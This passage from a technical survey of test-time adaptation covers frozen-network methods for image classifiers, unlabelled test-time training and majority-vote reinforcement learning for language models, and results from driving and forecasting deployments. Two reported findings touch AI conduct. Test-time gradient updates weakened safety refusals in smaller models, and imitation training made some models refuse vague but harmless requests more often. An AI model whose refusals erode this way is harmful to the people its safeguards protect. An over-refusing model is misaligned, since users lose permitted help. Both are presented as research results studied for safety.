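| ResNet-50, original release | 52.1% | 49.7% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-50, Torchvision release | 53.4% | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| Vision transformer | 67.7% | 54.0% | 71.2% |

Almost all of LAME's gain came from streams with unequal class proportions or with similar images close together. On the three correlated streams, which included video, it gained 6.7 points on average. On shuffled streams with balanced classes it didn't help, and in the worst cases it lost about half a point.

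In a shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 equally common classes, an image has only a 6% chance of sharing its class with any other image. Its closest neighbours therefore nearly always belong to other classes, and making its prediction agree with theirs can only introduce mistakes. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) later reported that LAME lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.5% to 54.1%, and from 32.6% to 24.7% on low-contrast images.

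LAME needed about half as much time and memory as Tent. It keeps no information from one batch to the next, so mistakes cannot build up, but it also cannot use earlier batches to improve during a long stretch of fog.

### TDA: a cache of earlier images

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Karmanov, Guan and colleagues, 2024) presents TDA, a method that keeps information from one image to the next without training anything. TDA adds two initially empty caches to CLIP's usual comparison of an image with phrases.

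The positive cache holds the features of up to three images for each predicted class. Once a class has three, a new image replaces the one with the highest prediction entropy if its own entropy is lower. The negative cache holds up to two images per class for which CLIP's predictions were moderately uncertain. For each of these images, TDA marks every class that CLIP gave a probability above 3%.

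With $f$ for the new image's features, $W$ for the phrase features, $Q_p$ and $Q_n$ for the stored image features, and $L_p$ and $L_n$ for their labels and marks, the class scores are

$$f W^{\top} + A(f Q_p^{\top})\,L_p - A(f Q_n^{\top})\,L_n, \qquad A(s) = \alpha\, e^{-\beta(1-s)}$$

*Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form. Karmanov and colleagues subtract the last term but also give the marks a value of −1, so the two minus signs would cancel. With their settings of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 5$, a stored "mug" image adds 1.21 to the score for "mug" if its similarity to the new image is 0.9, and 0.27 if its similarity is 0.6.

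The reason the negative cache helps is less clear, since the classes it marks will often include the right one. Each cache alone raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 59.8% to 60.8%, and the two together raised it to 61.4%. Processing 50,000 images took 16 minutes with the caches and 12 with plain CLIP. TPT, which trains a new prompt for every image by backpropagation, took nearly 13 hours and reached 60.7%.

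On ten datasets ranging from aircraft to satellite pictures, TDA raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 version of CLIP from 56.6% to 61.0%. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *The Illusion of Progress?*, using one standard prompt and the same conditions for every method, and found about half that gain, from 55.8% to 58.1%.

A cache of confident images also leaves out most of the stream. *ETTA* (Dastmalchi, An and Cheraghian, 2025) instead updates running features with every image. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* also replaces the cache, with one prototype per class. It reports 69.4% accuracy on the ten datasets, against 68.0% for TDA and 65.6% for CLIP. It also reports running at 92% of CLIP's speed on ImageNet, compared with 50% for TDA.

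### FOA: searching for a prompt

Some devices cannot train a network at all. A phone may lack the memory for backpropagation, and some chips have the weights built in. For these cases, Niu, Miao and colleagues proposed FOA, which adds a prompt of three vectors to a vision transformer's input. FOA finds good values for them by trial and error:

1. It draws 28 candidate prompts from a normal distribution.
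2. It runs the batch through the network once with each candidate.
3. It scores each candidate by the entropy of the predictions plus the distance between the batch's feature statistics and those of source images, summed over all layers. The source statistics need only 32 unlabelled images.
4. It outputs the predictions from the best candidate and moves the distribution towards the candidates that scored well.

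FOA also shifts the final features so that their running average matches the source average. On severe ImageNet-C corruptions, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per 50,000 images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 55.5% | 119 | 819 MB |
| Feature shift only | 59.1% | 120 | 821 MB |
| Tent | 59.6% | 259 | 5,165 MB |
| SAR | 62.7% | 517 | 5,166 MB |
| FOA, 6 candidates | 62.7% | 740 | 830 MB |
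| FOA, 28 candidates | 66.3% | 3,386 | 832 MB |

FOA saves memory, but with 28 candidates it took 28 times as long to run as the source model. Using the feature shift alone added almost no overhead and came within half a point of Tent's accuracy. FOA also worked on a network with weights rounded to 8 bits, reaching 63.5% accuracy.

When Niu and colleagues scored candidates by entropy alone, without the feature statistics or the feature shift, accuracy fell to 44.9%, well below the source model's. So searching for low entropy can lead to degenerate predictions even when no weight changes. With the full method, accuracy on images like those in training stayed almost the same as the source model's.

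### GAIN: deciding whether a correction is worth making

TDA adds its cached evidence to every prediction, whether or not it suits the image. In *Not Every Correction Helps*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate the benefit of a correction before applying it. Their method, GAIN, keeps the whole network frozen and stores only running statistics of the target features: a centre for each class, a measure of how much evidence supports it, and one set of feature variances shared by all classes.

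The centre for class $k$ starts at the classifier's own weight vector $c_k$, which counts as three images:

$$m_k = \frac{3\,c_k + \sum_i \omega_{ik} z_i}{3 + \sum_i \omega_{ik}}$$

Here $z_i$ are the features of earlier target images, and $\omega_{ik}$ is how much image $i$ counts towards class $k$. After the equivalent of nine images has counted towards a class, a quarter of its centre still comes from the source.

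For a new image, GAIN turns the distances to these centres into class probabilities $\hat q$, which are its proposed correction. It then calculates a second set, $\bar q$, in the same way, except that a class with little evidence gets a wider distribution. If $\kappa_k$ is the evidence for class $k$, including the initial three, its variances grow by a factor of $1 + 1/\kappa_k$. With the source prediction $s$, the estimated gain from the correction is

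$$G = \sum_k \bar q_k \log\frac{\hat q_k}{s_k}$$

The final prediction lies on a path between the source prediction and the proposal:

$$p_k \propto s_k^{1-\lambda}\, \hat q_k^{\lambda}$$

For each image, GAIN sets $\lambda$ to the value between 0 and 1 that gives the best expected log score, assuming $\bar q$ is right. There is only one such value, and a simple search finds it quickly.

Suppose the source model assigns two classes probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the proposal is 20–80. If $\bar q$ is 40–60, the gain is 0.09, the best $\lambda$ is 0.56 and the final prediction is 40–60. If $\bar q$ is 75–25, the best $\lambda$ is 0 and the final prediction stays at the source model's 70–30.

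After predicting the whole batch, GAIN adds its images to the statistics, weighting each image by the probability that the source model assigned to the final predicted class. If the correction has moved an image to a class to which the source model assigned 10%, the image gets a weight of 0.1. GAIN also lowers the prior probability of classes it has predicted often, which works against collapse.

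On the usual ImageNet-C stream, GAIN raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 44.2% to 61.9%. ROID and REM, which train normalisation parameters, both scored 60.8%. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the stream ten times. The last column gives the expected calibration error in points:

| Method | Trains by backpropagation | Round 1 | Round 10 | Calibration gap, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
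| Source model | – | 44.2% | 44.2% | 5.4 |
| CoTTA | Yes | 45.2% | 45.3% | 36.9 |
| ViDA | Yes | 56.6% | 54.9% | 32.9 |
| DPCore | Yes | 60.1% | 55.4% | 9.9 |
| PAID | Yes | 57.8% | 40.2% | 16.9 |
| AEA | Yes | 54.7% | 0.1% | 99.9 |
| REM | Yes | 60.8% | 61.8% | 13.7 |
| DOTA | No | 57.2% | 57.6% | 39.4 |
| GAIN | No | 61.9% | 62.5% | 6.5 |

Although REM looks safe here, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 0.1% over ten rounds of ImageNet-3DCC, a set of more realistic corruptions, while GAIN's rose from 60.5% to 60.7%. GAIN also used 0.81 GB of memory, compared with 26.8 GB for REM, and ran 15.9 times as fast as CoTTA.

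The comparison leaves out EATA, RDumb and ASR, which are among the strongest methods on long streams. ROID's calibration gap of 60.7 points also looks like an artefact. It nearly equals ROID's accuracy of 60.8%, which would require an average confidence of about 0.1%, the same as an even split between 1,000 classes. ROID's probabilities probably went through the final normalisation twice.

Most of GAIN's improvement comes from the stored statistics. Replacing every source prediction with the proposal gave 58.6%, and the best fixed $\lambda$ gave 61.0%, so choosing $\lambda$ for each image added about one point. This per-image choice improved calibration more, with a gap of 6.0 points for GAIN and 11.2 for full replacement.

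### Caches and averages can also go wrong

Stored statistics can accumulate errors much as weights can. Hoang and colleagues analysed collapse in a model that updated only its estimates of each class's mean and variance. GAIN stores the same kind of estimates. When Zhang and colleagues counted every image fully, regardless of the source model's confidence in its label, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 59.9% and the calibration gap nearly doubled, to 11.9 points.

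GAIN's check cannot catch all such errors, because $\hat q$ and $\bar q$ use the same class centres. If a centre has moved to the wrong place, both sets of probabilities are wrong. The check accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from having seen few images. As GAIN sees more, $\bar q$ approaches $\hat q$ and $\lambda$ approaches 1 for every image, so on a long enough stream it should accept nearly every correction. This did no visible harm within ten rounds.

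The statistics also become slow to change because GAIN never discards old evidence. Each corruption adds at most five images per class, while a full round adds at most 75. By the tenth round, the centres are close to a fixed average over all 15 corruptions, which would explain why accuracy stayed at about 62.5% from the second round on.

TDA's cache has a similar weakness. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models (Appendix)* (2024), the share of correct labels in the positive cache fell from 90.3% to 86.6% when its capacity rose from three images per class to six. *Mitigating Cache Noise in Test-Time Adaptation for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) mainly addresses these errors. A confidently mislabelled image is especially hard to remove, because only an image with lower entropy can replace it.

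The same rule can keep outdated images in the cache. If CLIP is more confident on clear images than on foggy ones, the clear images stay after fog arrives. RoTTA's memory avoids this by removing old images, but TDA ignores age. FOA's running average adjusts faster. Each new batch gets a weight of 10%, so the old average's weight falls to about half after seven batches.

A developer can delete a bad cache, but deciding when to do so poses the same problem as deciding when to reset weights.

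### What a frozen network cannot repair

LAME, TDA and GAIN start from features that the frozen network has already computed, so they cannot recover any information that the shift has destroyed by that point. Many networks turn negative internal values into zero. For example, if one channel normally has a value of 1 for mugs and 3 for bottles, and fog lowers both by 4, the network turns the resulting −3 and −1 into 0, and later layers cannot use this channel to tell mugs from bottles. Updating a normalisation layer's shift parameter could restore the difference by adding 4 before the values are set to zero.

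Tests with FOA directly measure how much accuracy is lost by keeping the weights fixed. Niu and colleagues used the same loss, entropy plus feature statistics, to adapt either a prompt or the normalisation layers. Searching for a prompt without gradient descent reached 65.4% accuracy, while training the normalisation layers by gradient descent reached 70.5%. Training the prompt by gradient descent reached only 64.6%, so the difference came from what the method could change rather than how it searched. On a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, the gap was wider, with 22.6% for FOA and 33.6% for the version that trained the normalisation layers. A prompt has less effect there because each convolution covers only a small part of the image.

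GAIN has the same limit on some corruptions, despite its higher average. On images blurred as if through frosted glass, the source model scored 21.2%, GAIN 44.1%, ROID 50.6% and REM 51.0%.

A method can also avoid backpropagation while changing the weights. *EVA-0* (2026) notes that FOA's search is practical mainly for small prompts, because it has to estimate how all the numbers in the prompt vary together. EVA-0 instead updates the model's weights, using two forward passes per image to estimate which direction lowers the loss. This avoids the extra memory that training normally needs, but the model can again forget what it learned.

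### Accuracy on other data after adapting CLIP

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is its accuracy on datasets it was never trained for. Adapting CLIP to one dataset could reduce its accuracy on the others.

Adaptation can reduce a model's accuracy on other data even when every weight stays fixed. CoOp, for example, learns a prompt for CLIP from labelled images. In the results that Karmanov and colleagues list for a vision transformer, learning the prompt from 16 ImageNet images per class raised accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% to 71.5%. But the same prompt lowered average accuracy on the ten other datasets from 64.6% to 63.9%, and accuracy on aircraft from 23.2% to 18.5%. The loss is reversible because the original prompts remain available.

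There is less evidence for adaptation without labels. Neither Karmanov and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues adapted CLIP to one unlabelled dataset and then tested it on another, so their scores do not measure forgetting. They show, however, that adaptation can lower accuracy on the data it adapts to. Sheng and colleagues tested SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, with seven methods that adapt to one image at a time. Without adaptation, SigLIP averaged 73.9% accuracy on the ten datasets. Only TPT raised the average, to 74.1%, and the weakest method lowered it to 68.9%. On ImageNet and its variants, six of the seven methods improved accuracy, by up to 4.5 points.

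The effect of adaptation also depends on the starting model. DPE, which adjusts its class prototypes as images arrive, raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 CLIP from 55.8% to 57.6%. When CLIP already had a CoOp prompt, DPE lowered the average from 56.2% to 51.0%, and accuracy on pet breeds fell from 86.9% to 61.4%. TDA raised the average in both cases.

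## 2024 to 2026: language models that train on unlabelled inputs

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it on a large collection of text. In post-training, the developer then uses examples and rewards to teach it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and answer in a certain style. If the model later trains on its users' inputs, it can forget anything it learned in either stage. Clean ImageNet images were enough to test an image classifier for forgetting, but no single test set covers everything a language model can lose.

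*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as any systematic drift that makes a model worse to use. Its test suite draws on 28 benchmarks and covers what a model can do, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. In one test, training an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on labelled legal data raised its scores for broad knowledge and instruction following by less than 1% but lowered its multilingual score by 16.4%.

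An average can also hide the loss of one fact behind the gain of another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measure the share $F$ of questions that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. They then subtract the share that guessing would produce. For questions with $k$ options and accuracies $a$ before training and $a'$ after it, the result is

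$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{(1-a)(1-a')}{k-1},\ 0\right)$$

Suppose a model's accuracy on four-option questions stays at 80%, while 10% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 10% go from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 1.3 percentage points of the first 10%, so the model has lost the answers to 8.7% of the questions although its score has not changed. It may still hold some of that knowledge but fail to use it.

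### Learning to predict the input

A language model can train on text without labels, because the text itself contains the next token the model has to predict. Dynamic evaluation, an old technique in language modelling, does this. The model predicts a passage, takes a gradient step on it and moves on to the next one, so recurring names and phrases become easier to predict. Unlike pseudo-labels, these targets cannot be wrong. But learning to predict questions does not necessarily make the model better at answering them, which is usually what a user wants.

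Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models on the text of unlabelled questions. Their method, TLM, lowers the question's perplexity:

$$P(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

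Training on the question helps with the answer only if the gradients for the two point in similar directions, as with the rotation task in test-time training for images. Hu and colleagues checked this condition on questions with known answers, and it held in 395 of 400 batches. But each batch pooled 50 questions, while TLM normally updates on one at a time, so the two gradients may conflict more often in normal use.

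TLM skips every question with a perplexity below about 20. Above that, it weights questions in proportion to their perplexity, so one with a perplexity of 40 counts twice as much as one just over the limit. EATA does the reverse with images and discards the most uncertain ones. This difference makes sense because an uncertain prediction often gives a wrong pseudo-label, whereas the next token in a surprising text is still a correct training target. The selection contributed little, raising the scores of Llama 3 8B by 0.6% to 5.1% and avoiding 4.6% of the updates.

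TLM keeps the original weights fixed and trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which have the same two-matrix form as ViDA's adapters. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on questions from four fields. The score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Field | Original model | Tent | TLM, trained before answering | TLM, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
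| Geography | 24.5 | 7.8 | 32.1 | 27.9 |
| Agriculture | 8.3 | 0.7 | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| Medicine | 12.7 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Finance | 23.3 | 3.7 | 32.4 | 24.6 |

Entropy minimisation damaged the model in every field. TLM's large gains came from training on the whole question set before answering. When the model answered questions as they arrived and updated once every 100 questions, it gained less in three of the four fields, and hardly anything in medicine. Hu and colleagues report improvements of at least 20% over the original models, but Llama 2 13B improved by only 16% on finance. Matching a reference answer's wording is also only a rough measure of correctness.

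To measure forgetting, they trained models on these fields and then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their graph shows that low-rank updates preserved more accuracy than updates to all the weights. This is direct evidence about one skill, but it doesn't show whether the models still refused the same requests or wrote other languages as well as before.

### Agreement among sampled answers

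A language model can also answer the same question many times and compare the results. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used agreement among these answers as the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. For each unlabelled question, their method does the following:

1. It samples 64 responses from the model and extracts the final answer from each.
2. It takes the most common answer as the label.
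3. It keeps 32 of the responses, giving each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. It updates the model to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions of one benchmark, then tested it on the same questions. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The accuracies were:

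| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | After TTRL | Llama 3.1 8B | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% | 23.3% | 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% | 30.8% | 34.1% |

After training, the Qwen model's average accuracy was higher on every benchmark than the original model's majority-vote accuracy, so the majority vote that supplied the first labels did not limit how accurate the model could become. On MATH-500, it came close to the accuracy of a model trained on the true answers. Training on one benchmark also improved accuracy on the others, so at least these related skills did not get worse.

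Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of the middle-level problems, so something other than difficulty was lowering its score. Training raised its accuracy on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut the average response from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and the original model may often have rambled without giving a usable answer. On the hardest level, accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

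On AIME 2024, the majority answer, which served as the label, was initially correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that this happened because the model's wrong answers were widely scattered. For example, ten responses might contain the wrong answer 12 twice, the right answer 7 once, and seven other wrong answers once each. The label would be 12, but the seven other wrong answers would still correctly get a reward of 0.

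The 92% figure is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Seven of the ten rewards in the example are correct, but the only positive ones go to 12, a wrong answer, and the right answer gets the same reward as the other wrong answers. An update on this question alone would push the model towards 12.

### When the majority is wrong

Taking more samples does not help if the model's most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this bias from the chance variation of a small vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. The majority of five samples is right 32% of the time, and the majority of 65 only about 5% of the time. A larger vote is more likely to select the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Without outside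 information, nobody can tell whether a confident answer is correct.

Training then strengthens the preference. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed an idealised update that maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from the current model. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

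$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real updates move in the same direction, but only part of the way. He et al. also trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using its confidence as the reward. Training changed the correctness of its most likely answer on only three of them.

This analysis treats each question in isolation, so it cannot explain how a model surpasses its original majority vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that all questions update the same weights. In their measurements, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The effect of the errors therefore depends on how they add up across many questions. A hundred error vectors of length 1 add up to a length of about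 10 if their directions are random, but 100 if they all point the same way.

After correction for sampling noise, updates from majority votes pointed in the same direction as updates from true answers on the same responses, for all five models tested. In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76 questions.

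Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true rewards also left the direction unchanged. But when Wilson and colleagues chose which rewards to reverse by a shared rule based on response length, the same number of errors ruined the direction. The pattern of the errors therefore matters more than their number. Training on true answers still ended with higher majority accuracy on new questions, so small differences between the two kinds of training do accumulate.

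Training by majority vote can ruin a model over longer runs. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer. With 512 or more, agreement among the model's answers kept rising while the rewards became less accurate. On a set of about 17,000 problems, even their most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

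The AIME 2024 experiment in *TTRL* is at the safer end of this range, since that test has only 30 questions. He et al. trained on 32 problems chosen because nearly all had a wrong majority answer, and accuracy on other mathematics problems still improved. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. After 600 steps, output probabilities on the training problems had shifted from the original model's about twice as much with 512 training problems as with 32.

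Random errors cancel out in large batches only within a single update, and a weak shared error can grow over hundreds of updates. This would explain why large datasets still lead to collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) supports this explanation. Removing the direction of change that the tasks had in common prevented collapse, and putting it back caused collapse again. In a neural network, correcting only an imbalance among the answers was not enough to prevent collapse, because another shared instability took its place.

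Training on a small question set can also fail. Wang and colleagues ran TTRL with five models on six benchmarks and reported the final accuracy rather than the best reached during training. Three of the 30 runs collapsed, and four more ended with lower accuracy than the original model. In the worst of these four, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. RENT, which rewards low entropy instead of agreement, collapsed in 11 runs.

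Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates on questions where the vote was close. It also stores the model's responses when they all agree on one answer, and trains on them again if a later majority disagrees. This preserves the model's earlier pseudo-labels, which may be wrong, although Wang and colleagues describe it as protection against forgetting. Adding the store raised accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4% in one test. With the full method, two runs collapsed and a third ended below the original model.

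Outside checks can correct a mistaken consensus. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers, so that a popular wrong answer need not keep gaining votes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews several such remedies:

- Requiring a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, before rewarding the majority answer worked about as well as using true answers. In one case, the average scores over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56.
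- Buying true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the developer chose the problems deliberately, but not when the choice was random.
- Using an unreliable tool to adjust the weight of each vote beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same tool to discard answers outright did harm.

When answers cannot be checked, *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding only those with strong support and using negative labels to narrow the search. This keeps the model from learning from weak majorities, but it can still learn from a strong majority that is wrong.

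### Training for one task and discarding the weights

A developer can avoid lasting damage by restoring the original weights after every task, as the standard version of test-time training does for images. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the usual practice for language models, in which the model takes a few gradient steps on the query or on related examples, answers with the updated weights, and then returns to the original ones.

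Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must supply the missing half of another pair. The model can train on the complete pairs. If there are three, it can practise solving each one using the other two as examples. Flipping or rotating all the grids in a puzzle gives further training examples. The target answer stays hidden, but the complete pairs give the model some labels, which a stream of foggy images would not.

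Most queries come without solved examples, so *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) builds a small training set tailored to each query. The method trains a low-rank adapter on this set and then answers the query. It trains only the adapter partly because updating all the weights on so few examples is unstable.

Because nothing carries over from one task to the next, each of a hundred similar puzzles requires its own training run. The update can also still damage the answer the model gives before its weights are restored. Antonelli and colleagues found that ordinary self-supervised updating on a prompt weakened refusals in smaller models but hardly affected the two largest.

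### Weights as a memory for long inputs

Temporary weights can also help a model read a long document. In a standard language model, each new token draws on all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, so the cost per token grows with the length of the text. Test-time training for long inputs limits attention to recent text and stores information about the rest in some of the model's weights. The model reads the document in chunks and takes a gradient step after each:

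$$W_k = W_{k-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_k(W_{k-1})$$

where $\ell_k$ is the next-token loss on chunk $k$. This is the same procedure as dynamic evaluation. A model trained in the ordinary way, however, has never had to learn starting weights that respond well to such updates.

End-to-end test-time training addresses this before deployment. The developer simulates the updates on training documents and adjusts the starting weights $W_0$ to minimise the loss on each chunk after the model has learned from the previous ones:

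$$\min_{W_0} \sum_k \ell_k(W_{k-1})$$

Since $W_{k-1}$ depends on $W_0$, the gradient has to pass back through the updates. This lets the model learn a starting point from which a few steps are useful, but it requires more computation during training before deployment. In-place test-time training uses existing weights in the network's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, as the temporary memory, so it doesn't need separate memory layers.

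With both methods, $W_0$ and all the weights outside the temporary memory persist from one document to the next. Changes to the memory last only until the document ends, so one user's text need not affect another's answers. The model can still forget within a document, because the memory has a fixed size and updates on later chapters can overwrite details from the first.

### What further learning costs

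When a developer keeps the updates, the learning rate and the adapter's rank limit how much the model can change. TTRL uses a peak learning rate of 0.0000005. Hu and colleagues used 0.00005 for questions from specialist fields and 0.000001 for reasoning problems. Over 5,000 steps in one direction, a parameter could move by about 0.25 at the higher of their two rates and 0.005 at the lower. In earlier tests on image classifiers, Marsden and colleagues linked higher rates to more forgetting.

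In *CapTrack*, Thede and colleagues trained language-model adapters of different ranks on legal data at a fixed learning rate, although this training used labels. Higher ranks improved performance on legal tasks more but also caused more forgetting elsewhere. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones involved the same trade-off. Harmon and colleagues also found that merging models in this way did not reliably reduce forgetting.

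A low rank therefore mostly makes the model learn less of everything, rather than specifically protecting general competence. In *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, low-rank updates may have preserved mathematical ability partly because they changed the model less. A fair comparison would match the two kinds of update on how much they improve the target domain, then measure what the model loses with each.

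The training objective affected forgetting more than the source of the data did. In a matched comparison, training models to imitate written answers lowered their general scores by 12.7% on average, while training them to prefer one answer over another lowered the scores by 2.7%. Imitation also made some models give much shorter answers and refuse vague but harmless requests more often. Replacing legal data with general data did not consistently reduce forgetting.

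Thede and colleagues also tested GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that TTRL uses. On average, it caused about as much forgetting as preference training, but some models became worse at following instructions and formats. The rewards came from labelled training, so they did not test what happens when a model reinforces a wrong consensus. The comparison with imitation raises a concern about TLM, which trains a model to reproduce its users' questions and could shift its style towards theirs.

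### One domain or a changing stream

These experiments on unlabelled inputs mostly stay within one domain. Zuo and colleagues start again from the original model for each benchmark, and list learning from a continuous stream as future work. Wang and colleagues also adapt to one benchmark at a time. Hu and colleagues' online test delivers questions gradually, but all from the same field. He and colleagues vary the number of mathematics problems but do not move to another subject. Methods that reset the model after each task can handle any sequence of tasks, but their results do not show what a model could retain from one task to the next.

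The settings are therefore closer to source-free adaptation or the original version of Tent than to the continual streams that exposed Tent's failures. Most of the models are also small, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. To test lasting adaptation directly, researchers could train one model on unlabelled questions about geography, then medicine, then finance, and save a copy after each stage. Testing every copy on all three fields would measure how much the model forgets of earlier fields, and running the CapTrack benchmarks on the same copies would measure how much its general competence and conduct deteriorate.

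## 2024 to 2026: evidence and rules from real deployments

Adaptation has produced less consistent gains on data from roads, power grids and factories than on synthetic corruptions, where experimenters control the shift and have every label. In some cases, a fixed model did better than an adapted one.

### Driving in bad weather

The standard test on real images is still ten rounds of ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow, run on a SegFormer trained on Cityscapes and scored by mIoU.

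*Hybrid-TTA* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) trains a student on an averaged teacher's pseudo-labels, as CoTTA does. But it hides random patches of each image from the student, which is trained to label the whole scene and reconstruct the missing patches. When the inputs seem to have shifted, Hybrid-TTA updates every weight. Otherwise it trains only small adapters, which hold 0.1% of the parameters.

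The survey by Maharana and colleagues lists higher scores for Tent and CoTTA than the original experiments produced. The speeds below come from Park and colleagues, who ran all four on the same workstation graphics card.

| Method | mIoU, original papers | mIoU, survey | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.7 | 56.7 | 7.98 |
| Tent | 52.3 | 54.2 | 3.61 |
| CoTTA | 58.6 | 59.3 | 0.10 |
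| Hybrid-TTA | 62.2 | 62.2 | 2.00 |

The original figures are safer to use. Wang and colleagues measured 52.3 for Tent and 58.6 for CoTTA, and Park and colleagues list the same two averages. The survey's average for Hybrid-TTA matches the original, but it gives a fog score of 74.2, while Park and colleagues report between 69.6 and 70.3 in the four rounds they print. The methods rank the same in the survey and the original papers, and Tent makes the model worse in both. One reason is that SegFormer has a single batch-normalisation layer, so Tent has almost no source statistics to replace.

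Hybrid-TTA's gain over the source model varies a lot between conditions. In the tenth round it scored 49.5 at night, compared with 40.3 for the source model, but only 69.9 in fog, compared with 69.1. Its night score was 44.5 in the first round, and part of the rise may come from familiarity, because every round repeats the same 400 images of each condition. A car would rarely see exactly the same view of a street twice. The stream also contains no clear-weather images, so the scores don't measure how much a model has forgotten about Cityscapes.

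Most of the improvement came from the hidden patches. Updating all the weights gave 59.3 without them and 61.9 with them. Switching between full updates and adapters added another 0.3 points, about twice the standard deviation between runs.

Speed also matters, and Hybrid-TTA is about twenty times as fast as CoTTA. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres between images at Hybrid-TTA's rate and 139 metres at CoTTA's. CoTTA spends most of its time processing altered copies of each image. Without them it ran at 0.56 images per second and still scored 57.6, which reduces Hybrid-TTA's speed advantage to less than fourfold.

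Segmentation scores are also a poor measure of how well a car drives. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tests updates to driving planners, which choose the car's path. One of them, PlanTF, learns by imitating recorded driving, so it has a target to train on, unlike the segmentation models. In the closed-loop test, the planner's choices move a simulated car while other road users follow their recorded paths.

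The usual measure of forgetting, like $F_i$, counts only what a model loses after it finishes learning a group of scenarios. Over 12 PlanTF runs, the closed-loop score changed by −0.007 on this measure, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the final score was 0.135 lower than the planner's score before any update, and 0.130 of that loss was already present when the planner had just finished learning each group.

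In the main run, one update switched PlanTF's result between success and failure on 26 to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it was learning. The net success rate fell by no more than 0.06 because new successes offset many of the new failures. An operator who had approved the old planner at particular junctions would have to check the updated one there again.

### Forecasts whose labels arrive late

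Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) show in *Training on the Future* that adapting a forecaster often helps very little once the experimenter handles time correctly. This is surprising because a forecaster eventually gets its labels, when the values it predicted are observed, which should make adaptation much easier than on a stream of foggy images.

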